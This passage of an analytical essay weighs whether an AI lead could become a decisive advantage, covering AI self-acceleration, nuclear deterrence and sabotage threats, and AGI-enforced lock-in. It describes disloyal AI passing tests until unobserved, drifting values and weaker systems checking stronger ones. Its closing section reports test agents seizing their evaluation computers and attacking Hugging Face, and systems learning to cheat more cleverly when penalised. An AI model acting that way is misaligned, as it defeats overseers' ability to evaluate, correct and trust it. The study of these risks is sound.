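Even a country with 90 per cent of world output might not keep that share. It would eventually approach the limits of technology and stop growing, and other countries would catch up. Davidson replies that the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources beyond the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. If the leader took 90 per cent of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, its rivals would have only a tenth, even if they later matched its technology.

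It is less clear that space would help a country become dominant in the first place. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries realised what was at stake. Davidson leaves this open. He explains how an economic lead might outlast the technology that created it, but the leading country would still have to defend its resources against rivals abroad and rebels at home.

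### How far behind the followers are

So far, followers have stayed close. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses an index combining many tests to compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. In an earlier comparison, the best open-weight models trailed by three months on average, or about 7 index points. A May 2026 update put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grew slightly, but the averages cover different periods and models, so the change may not be meaningful.

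The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test in which models interpret photographs of furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the lag if followers train their models with those tests in mind.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and finds a similar lag. In June, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51, which a closed model had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't measure how long it would take to gain the remaining nine points.

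In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its recent growth. If customers switch to cheaper copies, the leader has less money to reinvest, which weakens the hardware loop in Sytsma's model.

Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, so these figures also show roughly how far China lags. They are not exact because a Chinese company might keep a better model to itself. American companies can do the same. A leader that stopped selling access to its best AI would keep rivals from training on that AI's answers, but it would also lose the revenue, and spies might still steal its methods.

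Theft is worth less to a country without enough chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that the main improvements in AI algorithms bring larger gains when developers train with more computing power. As an extreme case, they consider this formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose the leader has algorithms of quality 4 and 4 units of computing power for training, while the follower has 1 of each, and their capabilities are 16 and 1. If the follower steals the leader's algorithms, its capability stays at 1 because it lacks the computing power to use them. Chip controls would then protect the lead almost perfectly. But if the leader's AI made the leader's algorithms 100 times better, the leader's capability would stay at 16 until it got more chips. The same need for computing power that makes copying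 useless would also stop an explosion driven by better algorithms alone.

The real relationship is probably less extreme. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms suited to huge computers because they had ever larger computers. A country with fewer chips would have more reason to look for algorithms that need less computing power.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

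AI companies report large gains from using their own systems. Anthropic's researchers said that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Its engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one comparison of research decisions, a Claude model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

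These figures are hard to interpret because more code isn't necessarily more progress, and a very small share can grow 100-fold and still be small. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers in a wider survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

To estimate whether such gains are enough, they ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three effects:

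(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

The ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research inputs is estimated at about 1, because both roughly tripled each year. More efficient algorithms in turn raise AI capability by about 6.5 on Epoch's index. For a lead to grow, the product of these two figures and the gain in research productivity per index point must exceed 1. Each extra point therefore has to make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

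Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. If Claude had no effect on researchers' productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, each point added about 9 per cent, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. For each point to add 15 per cent, Claude would have needed to make researchers about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research probably wasn't sustaining its own acceleration over this period, although the effect seems to be getting stronger.

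That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. By one estimate they cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, instead of three times. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the observed 9 per cent would exceed it. But if Claude only doubled researchers' productivity, each point added just 4 per cent, too little under either estimate. So we can't say with much confidence whether AI research is above the threshold.

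Fully automating AI research wouldn't settle whether a lead grows or fades. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Such a system might still not accelerate progress if each new discovery were harder than the last. Researchers may also need more chips for experiments, and AI may speed up only some parts of the work. If two stages of a process cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Local opposition, which led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could also slow the supply of chips.

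Two of the paper's authors discuss it in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI capabilities. They say the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration might be too narrow to create a 100-fold income gap. AI can practise endlessly on tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster. It may improve more slowly at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. A leader could then have an intelligence explosion in AI research but a fairly ordinary economy. Sytsma's single measure of technology doesn't allow for that combination.

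### Signs that a lead is compounding

The most direct sign that a leader's progress was feeding itself would be faster progress at a company whose staff and computing power had stopped growing. That may never happen, because companies keep adding more of both. They could instead give newer and older models to randomly chosen research teams and compare how much each team discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish such data, along with what they spend on people, experiments and running AI researchers. If the productivity gain per index point stayed well above 15 per cent, or a corrected version of that threshold, the leader's progress would be feeding itself.

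*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a related measure, modelled on the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next. Progress can also be rapid when the number is below 1, for instance because companies are buying more chips, so a run of record test scores is weak evidence that improvements are compounding.

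Acceleration at the leading company would not prove that its lead was growing, since its rivals might be accelerating too. We would need to see the gap in capability widen over several generations of models. That gap could widen even if the lag in months stayed the same, as in Bostrom's example of two projects six months apart. The comparison should include models that companies use internally but haven't released. If followers took longer to reproduce each new method after its release, that would also suggest the lead was growing.

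Among countries, evidence of a growing lead would appear in output and hardware. A leader would fit Sytsma's reinvestment loop if its share of the world's computing power kept rising and it paid for that growth from AI revenue instead of investors' money. A bloc with more than half of world output would meet Davidson's conditions for outgrowing everyone else if it also kept its technology from spreading.

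Followers may not have long to act on such signs. The reproduction number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and the companies hold most of the data needed to estimate that number. In Sytsma's simulations, if an intelligence explosion was under way, a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich had usually waited too long.

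## Whether a leader could subdue nuclear-armed rivals

A country could be a hundred times as rich as its rivals and still be unable to control them, because some of them could destroy its cities. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them led in AI, it would have to disarm the other eight, frighten them into obedience while they were still armed, or offer them enough to make cooperation their best choice. Otherwise it might dominate every country without nuclear weapons and still lack a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

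In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint collection by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that size and wealth give a country little power over a nuclear state. He cites North Korea, which has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. The United States still cannot safely invade it and has failed to make it stop building nuclear weapons. Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which a stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk, so a leader in AI probably couldn't coerce it on anything vital without disarming it first.

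### Ways to disarm a nuclear state

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to launch a "second strike", meaning retaliation with weapons that survive an enemy's attack. States hide missiles in submarines and move launchers by road so that no attacker can destroy them all. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI might find these weapons, or design a missile defence that could stop the surviving ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might knock out command posts especially quickly. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead in AI could make a successful first strike possible, and writes that such a strike could start and end a great-power war within hours.

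The attacker would have to succeed almost completely. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, roughly as many as China, and a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them. If a missile defence has a 95 per cent chance of stopping each of the remaining 60, three get through on average, and the chance that none does is under 5 per cent. Even if the defence has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that none gets through is only 55 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of losing no city, the attacker would need a defence that missed only about one warhead in 6,000. These figures treat each interception as independent, but one unfamiliar decoy might make them all fail.

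Fearon argues that even a rival without advanced AI could keep some weapons out of reach. It could build decoys, keep bombers in the air and let commanders choose between plans by tossing coins, which no AI could predict without information it doesn't have. A colleague suggested to him that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, navies could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, where enemy submarine-hunters couldn't follow. A state that faced a perfect missile defence could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities or hide them near its ports. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

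Hackers might instead cut the links between a government and its weapons. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored the links. States can disconnect the most important systems from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. These defenses would not help if an AI could blackmail or brainwash the people in charge. Fearon admits he has no answer to that, but doubts nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

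Control of space launch might also help a leader. A country with very cheap rockets could fill low orbits with interceptors that hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. It would need many interceptors, because satellites in low orbit keep moving and most are out of range at any moment. If one in a hundred were within range of the launch sites, stopping 100 missiles fired together would take at least 10,000 interceptors. A leader with automated factories might build that many, but its rivals could shoot at the satellites from the ground before it had finished. The interceptors would also be useless against a torpedo or a bomb already hidden in a harbour.

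Dominating space might be more useful to a leader that did not try to disarm its rivals. The leader could block other countries' launches and claim the resources beyond Earth that Davidson describes, without invading a nuclear power. Its rivals would have to decide whether to risk their cities over a satellite launch. Nuclear weapons are good at protecting a state's territory, but threats to use them are less believable when the loss is gradual and far away.

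### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

A defender has many options, but some are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia class, America's new missile submarine. Shipyards formally began building the first one in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031. If AI compressed decades of weapons research into a few years, an attacker might find a weakness and exploit it before the defender could replace anything so large. The defender could deploy decoys or smuggled bombs more quickly. The attacker would also need time to build its new weapons and train its forces.

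An attacker doesn't need to be certain of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much a government must stand to gain before a first strike is worth making:

minimum gain = (cost of attacking + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy. If the attacker loses 1 by attacking and would lose 1,000 to retaliation, a strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success is at least about 1,000 when π is 50 per cent, 112 when it is 90 per cent, and 11 when it is 99 per cent. Raising π from 90 to 99 per cent therefore cuts the required gain to about a tenth. Fearon's best reply is that nobody could tell 90 per cent from 99, because thousands of steps would have to work the first time and no general could rehearse them against a real enemy.

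A superintelligent system might defeat a nuclear deterrent in ways people cannot foresee. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether it could do so may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon considers such speculation useless for policy, because no government could prepare for an AI with unlimited powers or trust anyone with those powers.

Governments could settle some of the disagreement by experiment. A navy could let AI systems hunt its own missile submarines for months, with the crews free to use decoys, and record whether the hunters ever knew where all of them were at once. Finding most of them would not be enough, because one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. Tests of missile defences would be more informative if the designers didn't know which decoys to expect. Governments could also compare how long a new weapon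 takes to go from an idea to a working force with how long a rival takes to adapt. If attackers needed one year and defenders still needed eleven, Fearon's case would be much weaker.

For now, his conclusion seems fairly safe if the leader is only slightly ahead and its rivals are alert. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also told 80,000 Hours that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. The conclusion is less certain if the leader has several decades' worth of extra research.

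### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence with the atomic bomb, as the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. The most relevant period is the four years in which only the United States had the bomb. Americans disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, spoke of up to 20 years, while the scientists Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped oversee the project, had predicted three or four. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, using a design its spies had obtained from the Americans.

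The United States first tried to end nuclear competition by agreement. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Each proposal required one side to trust the other during the transition. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

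Other people wanted America to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy an unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, although he mostly proposed threatening war to make Moscow accept international control. President Truman's government never adopted preventive war as policy.

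Moral objections were one reason America didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, but an attack probably wouldn't have brought lasting control. America had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and crews needed days to assemble one. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that this would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But they thought it would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The monopoly also gave America little power to coerce. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin four months later.

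An AI monopoly could be far more useful than America's four-year nuclear monopoly, because a superintelligent system could design many new weapons, which the bomb could not help engineers do. It might also allow the bloodless disarmament that Bostrom imagines. But China and Russia can already destroy American cities, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1945. Large data centres, however, are much easier to find than the Soviet bomb programme was, since the government could hide it in closed towns and American planners had poor information about what to attack.

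### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to take advantage of this. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which each power threatens to sabotage any project that comes close to dominating the others. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, states would act before a rival's project succeeded rather than retaliate afterward. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, hope this would hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states had a more reliable system of verification. MAIM would therefore defer failure, and its supporters want to use the time to negotiate something better.

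For this to work, governments must be able to see what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, so a capable spy agency should learn a great deal. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis replies that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that its abilities may keep improving after training. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, and believe the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government can't make that threat credible without the information inspections would provide. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with espionage and add inspections later, which solves this problem only if the early espionage is good enough to make the threat credible.

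Saboteurs must also be able to do lasting damage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that data centres are hard to move underground because they are so large and hot, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that America or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Abecassis adds that developers could restart from a saved copy of a model. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games he has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

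Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it would reveal its intentions if it kept refusing to negotiate. However, MAIM also requires governments to leave their countries' AI facilities somewhat exposed, since heavy protection would look like preparing to seek dominance. Governments would probably struggle to persuade the companies that own those facilities to accept this.

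Each side also needs to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja's main proposed red line is fully autonomous AI research, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. Companies hand research over to AI gradually, and Abecassis worries that the final stage could be too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They add that a vague threat can work, since America has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

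But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a government might not notice that a rival's AI had taken over its own development, or might wrongly believe that it had. Abecassis prefers earlier red lines, based on the manufacture of advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power, because inspectors can monitor these more easily. These red lines would require states to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, or at least wait longer for them.

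Finally, the two sides would have to keep any fight small. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage and rises through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and then other targets, with chances to back down along the way. Mazarr objects that this misunderstands the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate. He argues that this ability made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM makes it the normal response to ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

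Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, and that a known escalation ladder with inspections would reduce them. This reply is good if governments already think a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival. Mazarr thinks they have little reason to believe this. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain power over the rest. If he is right, threats of sabotage could make governments fear sudden defeat when they otherwise would not.

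### Why the last moment may be the most dangerous

A weaker power may fight immediately because it can't trust a growing rival to keep to today's terms. In a 1995 article on the causes of war, Fearon called this the commitment problem.

Suppose a leader and a follower are competing for something worth 100, of which 10 comes before the leader has superintelligence and 90 comes afterwards. A war would destroy a fifth of whatever is still at stake. Today each side has an even chance of winning, so the follower can expect 40 from fighting. Once the leader has superintelligence, the follower's chance of winning drops to 5 per cent. Fighting over the remaining 90 would then be worth only 3.6 to the follower, and the leader would have no need to offer it more. Even if the leader gave up all of the first 10, the follower would get only 13.6 by waiting. An equal split would give each side 50, but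 the follower does better to attack now because nothing would make the leader keep a promise to split equally.

The follower may not be sure that the breakthrough will come. If it can expect 50 if the balance lasts and 8.6 if the leader breaks through (half of the first 10, plus 3.6), it should attack once it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 24 per cent likely. If it could attack just as well next year, it would have reason to wait for better evidence. The temptation to attack is therefore greatest when the evidence is strong and the opportunity is about to disappear, probably just before the leader gains a decisive advantage.

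Governments have taken such risks before. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and could be fought over even without an AI race. Mueller still expects deterrence to prevent most attacks, because leaders seldom knowingly take large risks. China might also be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use.

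A frightened follower could also rush out its own AI. An article for the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid that the other will get it first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models this case and concludes that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger, because the rival will go ahead anyway. That seems too strong, since one fewer reckless project should reduce the danger at least a little. The model also assumes that the loser has no second strike, which Fearon disputes.

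If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the commitment problem becomes much less severe. Suppose the follower's weapons would still work after the breakthrough and would let it keep 40 of the later 90. With half of the first 10, it would get 45 by waiting, more than the 40 it could expect from war. But both governments would have to believe this. Mueller advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but he admits that companies looking for investors have strong reasons to exaggerate.

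A secure deterrent would also prevent the leader from defeating its rivals by force, so the leader would have to offer them benefits in exchange for their cooperation, as Aschenbrenner proposes. They would have little reason to trust a deal that left them defenceless. To get a lasting agreement, the leader might have to let them keep enough weapons to punish it for breaking its word, and it would then have a settlement with its rivals instead of control over them.

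## Whether control could be kept for centuries

A leader that disarmed its rivals, or reached a settlement they could all accept, would still have to make the new order last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve such an order for millions of years. The paper begins with why earlier states fell.

### Why past orders ended

Foreign powers ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a state without invading it. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face no foreign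 armies, and its officials would have no richer countries to compare it with.

Rulers also die, and their successors may want something else. It is unclear how much this matters. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since a dictator ousted in a coup at 50 would not have ruled longer if he didn't age, whereas the Soviet and Chinese parties held power long enough for Stalin and Mao to die in office. AI systems don't age, and an institution that kept copies of them in many places would not lose them to an accident or assassination.

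New technology can help new values spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would disappear at "technological maturity", when a society has made every major invention. Finnveden and colleagues think it might stop mattering sooner, because a ruler with an overwhelming advantage could survive an invention that slightly favoured someone else's values.

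Other states fell to their own people. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers and police join them or do nothing to stop them, but robotic police like those Aschenbrenner imagines would do neither.

These examples explain why past instability is weak evidence about a world with advanced AI. They don't show that such a world would be stable, because no state has ever been free of all four problems.

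### Preserving, executing and defending a set of values

The argument that control could be kept for centuries is that an institution could preserve an exact record of its values, have AI systems act on that record faithfully, and stop anyone or anything from disrupting it.

Finnveden and colleagues make three large assumptions: AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person; its makers have solved alignment, at least for systems of roughly human ability; and the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and wants to keep it. On these assumptions, they claim only that a lasting order is feasible. They briefly discuss whether anyone would build one, and it's possible that almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change.

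To preserve its values, the institution needs more than a written constitution. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A future institution could store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had spent years learning what the founders meant, and consult it about new cases. The values could be almost anything, such as a commitment to democratic decisions, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion.

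Natural disasters would pose little threat. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. AI systems with nuclear power could keep running until sunlight returned.

People would be a greater threat. The institution would have to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. In the extreme case, it could assign each person an AI to watch them. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times what the world then produced. But if computing became 100 times cheaper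 and the economy grew tenfold, the cost would fall to less than 1 per cent of output. They expect far less surveillance to be enough.

They allow for three things that could still end a dominant order: a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of all usable resources, and a physical event that disrupted the whole universe. None is likely to do so in the next few million years. They are especially confident that an order could last millions of years on Earth, since it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that one could last a trillion years.

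### Copies that fail together

Much of this confidence comes from error correction, in which a computer uses spare copies of data to find and repair mistakes. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its constitution, compares them every year, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent chance p of going wrong in a year, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies fail together:

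chance of failure = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

When p is one in a million, this comes to about three in a trillion. Over a million years, the chance of losing the constitution would be about three in a million.

Suppose that in any year there is also a one-in-ten-million chance of an event that corrupts all three copies at once, such as a fault in the software that compares them. The yearly risk rises to about one in ten million, more than 30,000 times as high as before. Over a million years, it adds up to almost 10 per cent. Two more copies would make independent failures even rarer, but they would not reduce the risk of the shared failure.

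Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that error correction assumes independent errors. A meteor that destroys a whole computer, for example, would cause many errors at once, so they propose spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space. Distance is a poor defence, however, against a design flaw that every copy contains or a hacker who can reach them all. Finnveden and colleagues describe cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about defending the order, because some attacks might do worldwide damage under a single centralised system but not in a divided world.

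Identical copies of an AI system might all make the same mistake. An institution could protect itself by running different hardware and software in different places, much as some aircraft use flight computers of different designs. But AI systems with different designs might also start to interpret the constitution differently.

### Whether the AI would stay faithful

Faithful execution is the weakest of the three steps, and Finnveden and colleagues are less certain of it than of the other two. It requires AI that starts loyal and stays loyal as it learns.

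Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. AI of about human ability would be enough, and it could be slower or more expensive than disloyal AI, because the institution could ban the disloyal kind. Researchers could also take as long as they liked over testing. But the institution would have these advantages only after it had won. To win, it would probably have had to use the most capable AI it could build, under pressure from its rivals. If those systems were disloyal, nobody would get to work on the easier problem. Finnveden and colleagues accept this, and expect that a failure to solve alignment would probably leave AI in charge.

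An AI that begins with the right values may not keep them. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program as written, but learning is part of the program, and what the AI learns might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If an AI's values are too, any new experience could shift them slightly. If the AI instead kept its goals in a separate file, the institution could protect the file and would have little to worry about.

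An old instruction can also lose its clear meaning as the world changes. Suppose the founders told their AI to preserve democracy, and citizens later learned to copy themselves. If one citizen makes a million copies, the AI must decide whether each copy gets a vote. Whatever it decides, some of the founders might have called it a betrayal.

Even a small risk of changing the AI's values adds up over many updates. If the institution updates its AI once a year, and each update has a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving its values intact, the chance that they survive 1,000 updates is only about 37 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, each update would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of leaving them intact. This assumes that the institution never reverses bad updates, so most of the proposed remedies are ways to detect and reverse them.

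The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a version it had already tested. A system that has run for only an hour has had little time to drift or to learn, so resets would limit drift but hamper long research projects. Finnveden and colleagues suggest letting some systems gain experience while fresher copies check their work. For the most important decisions, the institution could restart the original AI and ask for its ruling. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

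A judge that woke up after 10,000 years would have a lot to learn before it understood the question, and whoever wrote its briefing could influence the answer. The institution could give different briefings to many copies and let them debate or vote. Voting would remove random errors, but it would not help if the same argument misled every copy.

The institution could also test its systems in simulated emergencies, but a disloyal system might behave well until it saw something the testers couldn't fake. Examining the system's internal computations might reveal its disloyalty, and Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop AI transparent enough for this. They also want testers that are at least as capable as the systems they test. This is easy if the institution never improves its AI, but if it does, it would have to use several weaker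 systems to check a stronger one.

The most drastic remedy is to limit what the AI thinks about. The institution could keep its systems away from arguments that seem to change their values, stop all philosophical inquiry, or even halt technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose. This might make the institution very stable, but it could never discover that its founders had made a mistake. If it halted technology too early, it also could not leave the Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one to two billion years. Constant resets and tests might also be cruel if the AI systems had feelings.

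Finnveden and colleagues also raise the possibility that all institutions which reflect freely would eventually reach similar conclusions about what is good. In that case, only an institution that refused to reflect could preserve very different values. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost any internal source of drift if it wanted to, though they admit they can't rule out every source. Their conclusion seems fairly safe for a stagnant society with simple rules, but it is much less certain for one that keeps learning.

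### Hanson's objection and Karnofsky's doubts

Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he adds to the list of things that have kept societies changing. Governments have never been able to monitor everything, new generations replace old ones, and elected leaders usually want to improve their countries instead of freezing them. Karnofsky thinks technology could weaken all of these, but he is less sure it could weaken competition between societies.

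The economist Robin Hanson pressed this point against him on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. A government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad, and will have to keep changing to survive. According to Karnofsky, Hanson expects populations to grow until almost everyone has to work constantly to stay alive. Hanson had already described similar competition among space settlers in a 1998 paper.

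Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might nevertheless end. The first country to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and take over. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and promise not to attack one another, or space settlements might prove much easier to defend than to conquer. Finnveden and colleagues assume from the outset a dominant institution, which would have no rivals left to compete with, so Hanson's objection is mainly to that assumption.

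The objection is harder to answer once the dominant order spreads through space. A settlement 1,000 light years away would wait 2,000 years for a reply, so the centre could not supervise it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest sending each expedition out with an exact copy of the original values and an agreed procedure for settling differences. That would work only if distant AI systems stayed faithful to both without supervision. If a few didn't, and they also expanded faster, the competition Hanson describes could begin again.

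Hanson also questioned whether immortal minds would stay useful. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he argued that digital minds would become less flexible as they gained experience, much as old software does, and that younger ones would eventually replace them. A reset would restore an old mind's flexibility but erase its experience.

The future could be predictable even under permanent competition, since competition might steadily favour the same kinds of mind, such as Carlsmith's locusts. Karnofsky therefore distinguishes a world that governments lock in deliberately, one that competition shapes predictably, and one that stays open. The open world might need special protection to keep it from becoming one of the other two.

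He also thinks that time favours lock-in. An open society can always choose lock-in later, but a few years under a government that wants it might be enough to make it permanent. If an open society had a 1 per cent chance of locking itself in each century, it would have about a 63 per cent chance of doing so within 10,000 years. That figure holds only if the risk stays constant, and a society that understood the danger could spend those centuries making lock-in harder. Karnofsky says that he is far from confident in his thinking here.

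### Whether today's systems keep to their instructions

AI systems in 2026 do not reliably stay within the limits their operators set. In the most prominent case, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, the agents gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training from human feedback that made modern chatbots possible, discussed the incident in November 2026 in the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks in Toronto. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but was speaking for himself.

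Paul Christiano argues that current training methods produce systems that aim for high scores, and that some cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a system sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. He thinks developers can't yet rely on any of the available fixes. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

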